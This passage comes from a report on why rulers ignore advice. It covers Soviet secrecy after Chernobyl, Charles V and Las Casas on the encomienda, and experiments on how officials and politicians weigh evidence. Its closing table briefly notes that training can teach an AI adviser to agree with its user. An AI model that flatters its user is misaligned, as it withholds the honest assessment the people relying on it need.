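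Gorbachev could fairly blame distorted information until 29 April, when the Politburo heard that the situation was catastrophic and the reactor practically destroyed. Two days later, with fallout blowing towards Kyiv, crowds that included many children marched through the city in the May Day parade. Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, the Ukrainian party leader, reportedly told colleagues that Gorbachev had threatened to expel him from the party if he mishandled the parade. That is hearsay, but neither man cancelled the parade, and cancelling it would have alerted the whole city that something was wrong.

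Gorbachev first spoke about the accident on television on 14 May. Suspilne's *Gorbachev* (1986) summarises the address, in which he said the government had passed on reliable information as soon as it arrived. He also attacked the United States and its allies for their response. Some Western reports had been wildly wrong, but Soviet secrecy had encouraged them. American intelligence analysts thought the official count of two dead was preposterous, although it was correct for the first day.

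Meanwhile, the government was hiding much of what it knew about people's health. By 12 May, hospitals were treating 10,198 people, according to secret records that the journalist and politician Alla Yaroshinskaya copied in 1991. On 8 May the health ministry had raised the permitted radiation dose tenfold, and fiftyfold in special cases. Yaroshinskaya believes this is why hospitals soon began sending patients home. Governments sometimes accept higher doses in an emergency, so the change alone does not prove bad faith, but the people receiving those doses had no way of knowing that the limit had changed. That August, officials recommended mixing contaminated meat with ten times as much clean meat to make sausages, and distributing them around the country.

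### The Politburo meeting of July 1986

On 3 July the Politburo met to hear the results of the government's investigation. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led it, put most of the blame on the station's staff but said that design faults had made their mistakes catastrophic. According to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), a working copy of the minutes, he said that steam raised the power about twice as much as the designers had expected, and that the rods could strengthen this effect as they began to descend.

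Gorbachev was furious with the experts. According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986), he told scientists and ministers that they had always promised everything was under control and had expected the leadership to look up to them like gods. He said the Central Committee could have prevented the accident if it had had correct and timely information. When a colleague asked Gennady Shasharin, a deputy energy minister, whether he had known the reactor was unreliable, Shasharin said yes, "but you will not find it in the papers", and added that Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, had been among those who resisted.

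Gorbachev had a good case, but he left out the party's part in the failure. He brought up Dollezhal's article, which the party's own journal had printed. The leadership had approved the stations whose locations he now criticised. The director of Chernobyl earned double pay for meeting his electricity quota, and other employees' pay also depended on output. The premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, admitted that the leadership had inflated the reputations of Aleksandrov and of Efim Slavsky, the minister of medium machine building.

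The government's response suggests that learning the truth earlier would have helped. Within six weeks of the explosion, engineers had announced that they would add absorbers to the remaining RBMKs and double the minimum number of rods. The government accepted these changes even though they made the reactors less economical. But Gorbachev was unwilling to sacrifice the power supply. When Shasharin said that the oldest reactors would have to close, Gorbachev replied that the idea was not serious. An earlier Politburo might well have refused to close them too, but it could have ordered the same changes.

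The meeting also shows how far the country had moved since Stalin. A senior KGB officer, Filipp Bobkov, told the Politburo that sabotage was ruled out, whereas officials in 1937 would have looked for wreckers. Slavsky, aged 87, told Gorbachev that he was shocked by the Soviet leader's criticism of the ministry. Savranskaya notes how much open disagreement there was. Some officials lost their jobs and several of the station's managers went to prison, but nobody had to fear execution for what they said at the meeting.

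### The account given in Vienna

Gorbachev told the July meeting that the government would not hide the truth from the public or the IAEA, but also that they should not rush to publish what anyone had said there. In August, Soviet experts led by the chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to the IAEA in Vienna. They were much more open than foreigners had expected. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* describes their admission that steam could raise the reactor's power. However, they blamed the operators for nearly everything and did not mention the fault in the rods, which Shcherbina had explained to the Politburo less than eight weeks earlier.

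The IAEA's advisers largely accepted this account in their first report. Some Western analysts then found that steam alone did not easily explain such a violent surge and suggested that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault in 1987. The advisers' revised report of 1992 gave the design much more weight. It also found that some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule. For example, no rule had banned running the reactor at low power, and the chief engineer had been entitled to let staff switch off the emergency cooling. The advisers still thought the operators had acted badly, above all by changing the test as they went along.

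Stalin read the result of the 1937 census and then kept it from the public. The Vienna account was a similar but milder case, since Soviet leaders had just complained that hidden information had hurt them, and their government then hid some from others.

### Did Chernobyl lead to glasnost?

The timing fits Gorbachev's claim. In the summer of 1986 his allies put reformers in charge of *Ogonyok* and *Moscow News*, which soon became famous for their boldness. When a passenger ship sank in the Black Sea on 31 August, killing more than 400 people, the government announced it within days. In December Gorbachev telephoned the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov to end his exile in Gorky. The CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* also describes how secrecy backfired and gave Gorbachev a new argument for openness. *Pravda* printed articles pointing out that the lack of information had encouraged harmful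 rumours.

But EBSCO's *Gorbachev Initiates a Policy of Glasnost* notes that Gorbachev had used the word glasnost since April 1985. Editors were testing it before the accident. In February 1986 *Pravda* published readers' complaints about special shops for party officials, and Yegor Ligachev, the party's second-ranking leader, publicly reprimanded the editor. Some of what followed Chernobyl would probably have happened without the accident.

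The Soviet government was also slowest to be open about Chernobyl itself, where a leader converted to openness by the accident might have been expected to start. In November 1988 Sakharov complained to Gorbachev in a letter that officials were obstructing publication of an engineer's account of the disaster. Soviet newspapers printed detailed maps of the contamination only in 1989, and members of parliament did not get the Politburo's secret health records until 1991.

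Gorbachev's later recollections are not reliable enough to settle the matter. Gorbachev (2006) wrote that the Politburo met to discuss the accident on the morning of the explosion, but its first full discussion was two days later. By the time he wrote this, he had good reason to want to be remembered for openness rather than for the initial silence.

Chernobyl most likely sped up a policy Gorbachev had already chosen. It proved to him that his officials could keep him ignorant, and a free press would be harder for them to control than their own reports. In that sense glasnost was a remedy for the dictator's dilemma. But the accident also helped him politically. The CIA's analysts say he used it to retire three elderly members of the Central Committee and remove others left over from Brezhnev's time.

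This lesson was easier to learn than the one Mao refused. Gorbachev had been in power for only a year, so he could condemn the secrecy without admitting that a policy of his own had failed. He could also keep his aims, because he still believed in socialism and expected honest criticism to make it work better.

### The lesson other autocrats drew

Greater openness did not keep Gorbachev in power. Journalists first criticized incompetent officials, then wrote about Stalin's terror, and then questioned the party's right to govern. In Ukraine, Belarus and Lithuania, anger about nuclear power strengthened movements for independence. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. In *Turning Point at Chernobyl*, Gorbachev (2006) suggested that the accident was perhaps the main cause of the collapse. That is hard to believe, given the failing economy, the fall in oil prices and the attempted coup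 of August 1991. But the openness that followed the accident made it much harder for the party to defend itself.

China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely. In a January 2013 speech, which a party journal published in 2019, Xi Jinping told senior officials that the struggle over ideology was an important reason for it. People had rejected Soviet history, Lenin and Stalin, he said, until party organisations hardly functioned and the party no longer controlled the army. A few months after the speech, the party leadership circulated an instruction, known as Document No. 9, telling officials to resist "historical nihilism", meaning criticism of the party's past, and Western ideas of journalism.

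Chinese officials have disagreed about the cause. The American political scientist David Shambaugh read many of the party's internal studies from the 1990s and 2000s and found that some writers blamed Gorbachev's reforms. Others blamed the decades of economic stagnation, rigid dogma and official privilege before him, and concluded that the party had to keep adapting. Xi's speech is much closer to the first group's view.

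In Russia, Vladimir Putin has also moved away from Gorbachev's example. A 2020 opinion article on the Carnegie Endowment's website argued that he was doing "exactly the opposite" as he prepared to stay in office until 2036. It also argued that the pandemic was showing that this kind of rule had failed, but Putin was still in power six years later.

It is unclear whether secrecy would have saved the Soviet Union. Ceaușescu in Romania and the leaders of East Germany rejected glasnost, and both regimes fell two years before Gorbachev did. The East German regime had depended on Soviet troops that Gorbachev was no longer willing to use, so its fall is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy alone. North Korea's regime has stayed closed and survived.

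An autocrat who accepts Xi's explanation still needs to know when a reactor is unsafe. The Chinese Communist Party has long tried to get such information without allowing openness. Reporters at Xinhua, the state news agency, write confidential reports for officials about problems that the public press is not allowed to cover. A leader can learn from these reports what his ministries have hidden, but the public never sees them and so cannot press him to act.

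## When the advice was moral: Las Casas and Charles V

Gorbachev could learn from Chernobyl without giving up his aims. The advice given to Charles V, who became king of Spain in 1516 and Holy Roman Emperor in 1519, was harder to accept. For most of his reign, Catholic friars told him that his American empire rested on theft and that he would answer to God for it. This was advice about ends, because it questioned the conquest itself. Charles turned part of it into law in 1542, but in 1545 he withdrew the clause the colonists hated most.

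### The encomienda and the case against it

An *encomienda* was a grant by which the king, or a governor acting for him, assigned a colonist one or more native communities. The communities owed the colonist tribute and labour, and in return he had a duty to protect them and have them taught Christianity. He did not own their land, and in law they remained free subjects of the king. In practice many colonists worked them to death. On Hispaniola, Spain's first large colony, forced labour, war and disease killed nearly all the native people within a few decades.

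In December 1511 the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told Hispaniola's colonists in a sermon that their cruelty had put them in mortal sin. Bartolomé de las Casas, a priest on the island, went on living off native labour. According to *Prophet and apostle*, he took part in the conquest of Cuba and received an encomienda there as a reward. By his own account, he had a crisis of conscience in 1514. He gave up the grant, later joined the Dominicans, and campaigned against the system for the rest of his life.

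The friars argued that the native peoples owned their lands and had done Spain no harm, so Spain had no just cause for war. The pope had asked the Spanish crown to convert them, but in the friars' view this gave no one a right to their property or labour. Forced labour also defeated the religious purpose, since it killed the people the friars hoped to convert. The Church taught that a thief cannot receive absolution until he gives back what he stole, and some friars applied this to everyone who profited from the conquest. A king who believed them therefore had reason to fear hell for himself.

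Charles had accepted much of this long before 1542. In 1523 he told Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, not to grant encomiendas there, because God had created the Indians free. Cortés had already given encomiendas to his soldiers, and he replied that the colony could not survive without them. *Ensayo histórico sobre la legislación de los estados españoles de ultramar* relates that around 1529 a meeting of jurists and theologians in Barcelona again advised that Indians were free and that nobody should grant them to colonists. Colonists continued to receive these grants after the meeting.

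Charles resisted advice that challenged his authority. When Pope Paul III threatened in 1537 to excommunicate anyone who enslaved Indians, Charles persuaded him to withdraw the threat. In 1539 Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, argued that neither the pope nor the emperor had any right to give away the Indians' lands, though he left Spain other grounds for being there, such as a right to preach. That November Charles ordered the prior of Vitoria's convent to stop his friars from debating the subject. Charles would discuss how to treat his American subjects, but not whether he had any right to rule them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect powerful people to allow moral reflection only within limits like this one.

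### How Las Casas reached the king

Las Casas had known the court since 1515 and had argued his case before Charles in 1519. He returned to Spain in 1540 with recommendations from the bishops of Mexico and Guatemala. Charles was in the Low Countries, so Las Casas wrote to him and cultivated Cardinal García de Loaysa, president of the Council of the Indies, which governed the American colonies from Spain. When Charles reached Valladolid in January 1542, Las Casas followed him there.

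By then Charles had good reason to distrust the Council. *¿Por qué se decretaron las Leyes Nuevas de 1542?* (Masters 2022) reconstructs a corruption scandal there from lawsuits and two documents in the Escorial library that historians had overlooked. Diego de Almagro and Francisco Pizarro, who had conquered Peru together, had become enemies, and both had been buying influence at the royal court. In 1535 Almagro gave an agent 40,000 ducats to bribe the leading councillors, and he later arranged for his son to marry the daughter of one of them. Pizarro gave rich encomiendas to councillors' relatives. After Pizarro's brother Hernando had Almagro executed in 1538, the two factions sued each other, and each exposed the other's connections. By early 1541 they had challenged the impartiality of most of the Council.

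Charles brought in judges from another council, and the Pizarros tried to bribe them too. A visitor offered Mencía de Esquivel, the wife of one of these judges, a thousand gold coins for a necklace and asked her not to tell her husband, but she did. A courtier reported this to Charles in March 1541, and a memorandum from about the same time urged him to investigate the Council.

Masters finds no record of Las Casas accusing the Council of corruption before April 1542, so he probably did not start the inquiry, although many historians credit him with it. But the scandal gave him an unusually good hearing. Charles ordered several outsiders to join the Council and listen to Las Casas. *The New Laws* (Wagner and Parish, 1968) cites a royal chronicler's account of how Las Casas read to them at a fixed hour for many days. He described massacres in one region after another and named the conquerors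 responsible.

The inquiry ended in February 1543. One councillor had to pay 17,000 ducats and retire to a monastery, and another lost his post. Loaysa escaped punishment, although the investigator found that he had accepted large gifts of gold.

Loaysa had once been Charles's confessor and had scolded him by letter for overeating. Catholic kings routinely had such advisers. Dewald (2017), reviewing Nicole Reinhardt's history of royal confessors, notes that the kings of seventeenth-century Spain and France had to confess their sins regularly and accept a priest's criticism. Loaysa's gold shows that a moral adviser can be candid about the king's private faults and still be bribed on matters of state.

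### The New Laws

Charles signed the New Laws on 20 November 1542. According to the preamble, in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, he had heard the matter argued in person several times. He forbade anyone to enslave Indians for any reason, including rebellion, and ordered judges to free those whose owners could not prove a lawful title. Officials, bishops, monasteries, hospitals and the main culprits in the feud between Pizarro and Almagro had to surrender their encomiendas at once. Most other colonists could keep theirs for life, though judges were to reduce the largest. Nobody could grant a new one, and when a holder died, his Indians would come under the crown.

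Las Casas had asked for more in a written opinion, now in the Library of Congress. He wanted Charles to abolish the encomienda, free enslaved Indians, settle the colonies with farmers and end armed conquest. Charles chose to let the encomienda die out gradually. He also let expeditions continue under stricter rules, which required them to take friars along and acquire native goods only by barter.

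Many of these provisions repeated older decrees that colonists had ignored. Masters thinks the main novelties were officials' efforts to publicise and enforce the laws, and rules banning councillors from improper dealings with the people whose cases they judged.

### Revolt and repeal

The same laws had different results in Mexico and Peru. In Mexico the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, held back enforcement, as *New Laws of 1542* recounts, and the colonists sent protests to Spain instead of taking up arms. Blasco Núñez Vela, the first viceroy of Peru, arrived in 1544 and insisted on applying the laws immediately. Nearly every leading colonist in Peru had taken a side in the feud, so the clause about its culprits threatened most of them. Gonzalo Pizarro, another of the brothers, raised an army. Núñez Vela's own judges arrested him and put him on a ship, but he got free and gathered troops. Pizarro's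 men killed him after a battle near Quito on 18 January 1546.

Charles had already given way. On 20 October 1545, when he knew of the rebellion but not how it would end, he repealed the clause that barred new grants and stopped inheritance. A colonist could again leave his encomienda to a widow or child.

Charles was under pressure from friars as well as rebels. The heads of the Franciscans, Dominicans and Augustinians in Mexico had travelled to Europe to argue that the colony, and the work of conversion, depended on the encomenderos. Charles could therefore follow friars' advice in retreating from the laws, much as he had in issuing them in 1542.

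To recover Peru, Charles sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, with the repeal and the power to pardon. Most of Gonzalo Pizarro's followers deserted, and Gasca had Pizarro executed in 1548. Gasca then shared out vacant encomiendas among men who had joined the king's side. These grants helped Charles regain Peru, though he had earlier tried to abolish encomiendas.

### Conscience or control?

Historians disagree about why Charles issued the laws. Many emphasise his conscience and Las Casas's influence. Others think he wanted to stop the conquerors from becoming a hereditary nobility, too rich and too distant for him to control. Masters argues that neither account explains the timing, which he says depended on the Peruvian bribes. But he accepts that Las Casas and his allies shaped the clauses on native people.

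The most famous clause cannot settle the matter, because ending inheritance served both purposes. Las Casas knew this and, according to Wagner and Parish, told the Council that taking Indians away from the colonists would bring the king millions in revenue.

The clauses that cost Charles money are better evidence of conscience. One ordered the pearl fisheries to close if native and African divers could not work there without a risk of death, because the king valued "the preservation of their lives" above his profit. By 1542 he had little revenue to lose there, since divers had nearly exhausted the richest beds, off the island of Cubagua. The ban on slavery cost him more because the crown had taken a share of the captives, though tribute from free people could offset some of the loss. Charles also signed the laws months into a new war with France, when a king who thought only of power would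 probably have waited rather than provoke the colonists who sent him silver.

Later events fit control better. In 1549 Charles told encomenderos to stop taking labour in place of tribute, but royal officials kept drafting native workers themselves. From the 1570s, under Charles's son Philip II, they sent about 13,000 men a year to the silver mines of Potosí. The crown had taken control of forced labour from the colonists without ending it. The ban on slavery lasted longer than the ban on inheritance, but in 1608 Philip III allowed soldiers to enslave Mapuche rebels in Chile, where a long war was going badly.

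Charles's conscience therefore seems to have influenced what he was willing to order, though the crown's interests had more influence on which orders survived. We cannot tell from one king how often this happens, and historians remember Charles partly because he listened more than most conquerors did. But his case shows that a powerful ruler may seek moral advice, write it into law, and then retreat when enforcing it threatens his revenue or control.

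Some stories exaggerate how far Charles was prepared to go. An anonymous writer in Peru claimed in 1571 that Charles had wanted to give the country back to the Incas until Vitoria talked him out of it. Historians generally doubt this, and the writer was trying to discredit Las Casas.

### The debate at Valladolid

Charles returned to the question after the repeal. In 1549 the Council of the Indies warned him that men on distant expeditions would not obey instructions to behave justly. On 16 April 1550 he ordered all new conquests to stop while scholars decided how Spain could conduct them lawfully. Pedro de Valdivia continued his conquests in Chile despite the order.

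A panel of about fourteen jurists, theologians and officials met at Valladolid that August. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar of Aristotle who had never seen the Americas, spoke for about three hours in defense of the conquests. He argued that the Indians deserved punishment for idolatry and human sacrifice, and that they were natural inferiors who would benefit from Spanish rule. He also argued that war would save people from being sacrificed and make it safe to preach.

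Las Casas read his reply aloud for five days. Danver's *In Defense of the Indians* quotes his answer to the charge of inferiority, that these peoples had well-ordered states "long before they had heard the word Spaniard." He said that Christians had no right to punish unbelievers who had never been their subjects, and that nobody could spread a faith of love by force. On human sacrifice, his most difficult point, he answered that a war would kill many more innocent people than it rescued. He added that people who sacrificed human lives to what they believed was the true God were making an understandable mistake.

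The judges met again in 1551 but did not issue a ruling. Both speakers claimed to have won. The government refused to let Sepúlveda print his book on the subject, while the city council of Mexico voted to send him gifts. Philip allowed new expeditions again from 1556, the year he succeeded his father. In 1573 he ordered officials to call them "pacifications" and restricted the use of force without forbidding it.

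The debate left Spain's policy more cautious on paper. It could hardly have done more, because Charles had asked the judges how to conquer justly, not whether to leave. Even so, he had halted his own expansion to hear their answer, though no immediate threat had forced him to.

### Advice that suited the crown, and advice that did not

In 1516, in one of his earliest proposals, Las Casas suggested bringing enslaved Africans to the Caribbean to spare the Indians. Other colonists and friars were asking for the same thing, and in 1518 Charles gave a courtier a licence to ship 4,000 enslaved Africans. The courtier sold the licence to merchants. Las Casas later concluded that enslaving Africans was as unjust as enslaving Indians, and he was not sure that his ignorance would excuse him before God. The New Laws did nothing to free the Africans. Moral advisers can be badly wrong, and a ruler who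 follows only the convenient parts of their advice may end up acting on the parts that are wrong.

Near the end of his life, Las Casas gave Philip II advice at the other extreme. In *Twelve Doubts*, finished in 1564, he argued that every conquest in the Americas had been unjust and that everyone who had profited owed the money back, including the tailors and doctors whom encomenderos had paid. He said the king owed restitution too, and had to restore the heir of the Incas, then living in the mountains beyond Spanish control, as ruler of Peru. In return, the Inca would recognise Philip as overlord, pay him a yearly tribute and release him from the debt for the treasure Spain had taken. Wagner and Parish call the scheme visionary, but it shows that Las Casas was still looking for terms a king might accept.

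The two proposals are hard to compare, because they went to different kings and the second demanded far more. In 1542 Las Casas could tell Charles that justice would make him richer, but he had no such argument for giving up Peru. In 1566, the year he died, he begged the Council to call one more meeting of scholars to consider his conclusions. Philip called a great meeting on the colonies in 1568, but its main business was to strengthen royal authority and raise more money. He then sent a new viceroy to Peru, Francisco de Toledo, who captured the last Inca ruler, Túpac Amaru, and had him beheaded in the main square of Cuzco in 1572.

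## Do officials change their minds when shown evidence?

We cannot test whether Charles V would have kept his law if Peru had not revolted. Experimenters can isolate the effect of disliking evidence by showing the same accurate evidence to two randomly chosen groups, giving only one group a reason to dislike it, and comparing what the groups do with it. But participants usually make much less important decisions than kings do.

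### How much weight people give to advice

Most experiments on advice share a design. Someone estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise the first guess. The *weight of advice* is how far they move:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who guesses that a jar holds $20 in coins, hears someone else guess $30 and settles on $23 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If the two people are equally good at guessing, averaging their guesses is usually best, because their errors partly cancel out.

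Most people move less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 sets of data covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32 per cent of the way towards an adviser who seemed poor, 37 per cent towards one they knew little about, and 48 per cent towards one who seemed good. Age and sex made no detectable difference. Living in a more individualistic country made none either, though *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) notes that most of this research comes from the West. People therefore listen more to advisers who seem to know more, but they should often move more than halfway towards a real expert.

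### Does power make people ignore advice?

In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), See, Morrison and colleagues asked 208 people about to start a business degree how much power they had at work, and asked their co-workers how readily those people took advice. Co-workers rated the more powerful people as slightly less ready to take advice, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how good a leader the co-workers thought each person was. Because powerful people may differ from others in many ways, the team then tried to make people feel powerful.

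In one experiment, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. Each then spent two minutes writing about a time they had power over others, a time they lacked it, or their recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's estimates, which were in fact correct to the nearest dollar. Those who wrote about having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. The first group was also more confident, although its guesses had been no more accurate.

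In a final experiment, 126 students received real guesses of mixed quality as advice. The powerful gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the others. According to the paper's abstract, the powerful ended up less accurate. Their estimates of university fees were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the others, but a gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if power had no effect.

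Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) reported much larger effects in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*. Their 132 students did a similar exercise with coin jars, and those who felt powerful gave advice a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.63 for those who felt powerless. In another experiment, some participants learned that their adviser was among the top 5 per cent of guessers. The powerful completely ignored this expert's advice on 56 per cent of their guesses, and the powerless on 7 per cent. The powerful also felt more competitive when their adviser was an expert. In a fourth experiment, everyone wrote about having power. Participants who expected to compete later with their expert adviser ignored the advice on 39 per cent of guesses, compared with 15 per cent for those who expected to cooperate.

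If these results are right, a ruler might ignore the best adviser as much as a mediocre one, unless he saw the adviser as a partner. But the smaller effects that See and colleagues found are a safer guide. The gap between the powerful and the powerless in the coin exercise is more than five times the one they found. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure* (2025) also reports that Harvard dismissed one of the three researchers behind that exercise, Francesca Gino, after an investigation into alleged misconduct. The allegations that prompted the investigation concerned other papers, and *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (Byrne, 2025) quotes her denying any academic misconduct. Her two co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind her papers, that she had been involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, though the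 site does not vet such answers.

Even those results depend on having people write about a remembered event, an exercise with its own problems. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, compared this exercise with giving people real control over other participants' lottery tickets. Among their 1,632 participants, those who did the writing exercise were more likely to guess what the researchers were testing, so some may have behaved as they thought powerful people should. Power made people describe themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, but it did not clearly change their choices when money was at stake. The study did not test how people respond to advice. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, two common exercises of this kind did not even make people feel more powerful. See and colleagues had checked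 only how the remembered event made people feel, and that feeling may have faded before they saw the advice.

The workplace survey avoids this problem, but the link it found was weak. The experiments are some evidence that power makes people more confident and less open to advice, but they don't show that the effect is large.

### Politicians and officials who misread figures

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) surveyed 954 Danish politicians for *The Role of Evidence in Politics*. Each politician compared performance figures for two suppliers of a public service and said which had done better. Some saw suppliers with neutral names, such as School A and School B, while others saw one identified as public and the other as private. The left and right in Denmark have long disagreed about public and private provision.

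The labels made a large difference. More than eight in ten politicians read the figures correctly when the answer suited their views, compared with about four to six in ten, depending on the test, when it did not. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery.

The researchers gave some politicians several sets of figures that all pointed the same way, expecting the extra evidence to move them. Instead, it made prior attitudes more influential, according to the team's own summary, Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*. This resembles Bénabou's model, in which very bad news can push a group into denial. These politicians may not all have been fooling themselves. Someone who has followed private schools for twenty years could reasonably give little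 weight to one small table, and may have answered from experience, but more evidence should then have moved them. A sample of 1,000 Danish citizens gave roughly the same results as the politicians.

Politicians may be harder to correct, however. Christensen and Moynihan compared them with the public in *Motivated reasoning and policy information* and found them more resistant to attempts to reduce the bias. Asking politicians to justify their answers, for example, made them rely more on their existing views, perhaps because defending a position is a large part of their job.

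Officials whose job is to be impartial make similar mistakes. *Biased Policy Professionals*, by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, reports an experiment on staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. According to a World Bank brief, some saw a table of data on whether a skin cream cured a rash, while others saw the same numbers presented as evidence on whether minimum wages reduce poverty. About 65 per cent of the World Bank staff who saw the skin-cream table read it correctly, compared with about 45 per cent of those who saw the minimum-wage table. The errors were in line with people's political leanings.

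Officials might read a real report more carefully, since a wrong answer in this survey harmed no one. They would also have colleagues to argue with. In a further experiment, Banuri and colleagues let staff discuss problems together and found that this may reduce some of their biases. Discussion is less likely to help when everyone shares the same politics or the most senior person speaks first.

### Officials who wanted research and used it

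Evidence from Brazil is more encouraging. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In the first, mayors and other local officials could pay to learn what studies of a policy had found. Many did, and they offered more for studies with larger samples. After seeing the results, they changed their estimates of how well the policy worked.

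The second experiment tested whether mayors would act on evidence. The researchers invited some mayors, chosen at random, to a short session on evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes on time. More than a year later, municipal staff reported whether they were sending such letters. Informing the mayor had raised the chance of this by 10 percentage points, or about a third. This is a real change in policy, though the evidence did not lead most of the mayors who heard it to adopt the letters. The letters were also cheap, brought in money and offended no party, so the experiment cannot show how the mayors would have treated evidence against a programme they had campaigned on.

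In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied policymakers and researchers at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants predicted how well a programme would work, saw results from a study of it, and then revised their predictions. Participants changed their predictions more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

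A small bias like this can add up. An official who reads one encouraging study and one equally discouraging study should end up where he started, but these participants would tend to end up more hopeful. Stalin's persistent faith in branched wheat was an extreme case. People who attend a workshop on evaluating programmes are probably keener on evidence than most officials, so the bias may be worse among other officials.

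Even officials who believe the evidence may not act on it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed 30 American cities that had run 73 trials with outside help. The trials tested small changes to how the cities communicated with residents, such as rewording a letter about an unpaid bill. These officials had asked for the evidence and helped to produce it, but the cities later adopted the tested version in only 27 per cent of cases. Strong results made adoption only a little more likely.

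The strongest predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent the letter. Cities kept the new version 67 per cent of the time when a trial had changed an existing message, but 12 per cent of the time when it had required a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia. An existing letter goes out every month anyway, but someone has to find the staff and money for a new one, and nobody may be responsible for doing that.

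### Technical questions and political ones

The pattern across these studies is rough, but officials tend to accept evidence on technical matters where they have little at stake, such as the wording of a tax reminder. They resist it when it bears on something they identify with, such as public schools, and they often fail to act on it when that would require a new routine.

Several results do not fit an explanation based on identity. People gave too little weight to advice about the coins in a jar, which have nothing to do with their politics. Vivalt and Coville's participants favoured good news even about programmes that did not divide them by party. People may identify with their own first guess, or with the hope that aid works, but if any opinion can count as part of someone's identity, then identity cannot explain why people resist some evidence and accept other evidence.

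People sometimes accept evidence even on subjects that divide them. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) gave Americans evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides tended to move towards the evidence, if they moved at all, and no group clearly moved away from it. This seems to conflict with the Danish result that more evidence made matters worse, but a person can misread an unwelcome table and still become slightly less sure of their opinion. The Danish survey tested how politicians read the evidence by asking which supplier had done better, a question they could treat as a chance to defend their side. Guess and Coppock measured whether opinions changed.

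Many of the Brazilian mayors started sending letters that their municipalities had not sent before, which does not fit the inertia explanation very well either. One plausible reason is that the researchers spoke to mayors, who could order a new letter, while the American trials usually involved staff in a single department. If so, inertia should matter less when the person who accepts the evidence is in charge.

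Evidence may also work better when it tells politicians what their voters think. Before a vote on a spending proposal in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico's residents and sent the local results to a randomly chosen half of the state's lower house. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that those members were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. This was a real vote on a political subject, but the information bore on the members' chances of re-election. The chamber has only 70 members, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

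How much research politicians use still differs by party. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Alexander Furnas and colleagues, 2025) found that reports from Democratic-controlled congressional committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those from Republican-controlled committees. This comparison is not an experiment, and committees can cite research to support decisions they have already made.

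### From students and mayors to rulers

A student who writes about power for two minutes is in a very different position from Mao in 1959, so the exercise may understate what decades of being obeyed do to a person. No experiment can test this directly, because researchers can't assign people to rule a country that long. The exercise also leaves out how rulers come to power. A man who has beaten his rivals by trusting his own judgement may have been unusually sure of himself from the start.

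The mayors are closer to the rulers in this report because they govern. But they face elections, courts and auditors, and a town that collects little tax soon runs short of money. New Mexico's legislators changed their votes when they learned what their constituents wanted, but a ruler whom nobody can remove has much less reason to follow public opinion. The Brazilian result therefore applies best to advice that serves a ruler's own aims, such as how to collect more tax. It gives little evidence of whether he would accept advice to take less grain from starving villages.

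The failures probably carry over more easily to autocrats. Danish politicians misread figures about road maintenance even though opponents and journalists could have corrected them in public. A ruler who has silenced such people has the same bias and fewer chances to discover it. But if he does accept a piece of evidence, he can order a whole country to act on it, with good or bad results, as China's leaders did with Song Jian's population projections.

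In all these experiments, people also saw evidence that no frightened official had softened, and nobody risked prison by presenting it. About half of the Danish politicians still misread figures they disliked, so giving people accurate information would not by itself stop them from rejecting it. The rest read the figures correctly, which they could not have done if a subordinate had changed the numbers first.

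## How AI advisers would differ from human ones

Kraval' presumably left the famine out of his census report because Stalin could have him shot. An AI system in his place would not have had that reason to omit it. But advice also fails for reasons other than fear, and AI would affect each one differently.

| Why advice fails | Likely effect of an AI adviser |
|---|---|
| Advisers fear punishment | Removes the fear, but training can teach a system to agree with its user |
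| Advisers want promotion | Removes the ambition, but the company selling the system wants to keep its customers |
| An able adviser may betray the ruler | Depends on who built the system and whose side they are on |
| Officials send false reports | Helps if the system has data those officials do not control |
| Checking advice takes time and expertise | Makes checking much cheaper |
| The ruler picks advisers who agree with him | Makes this easier, because he can have the adviser altered |
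| The ruler does not want to know | Changes little |

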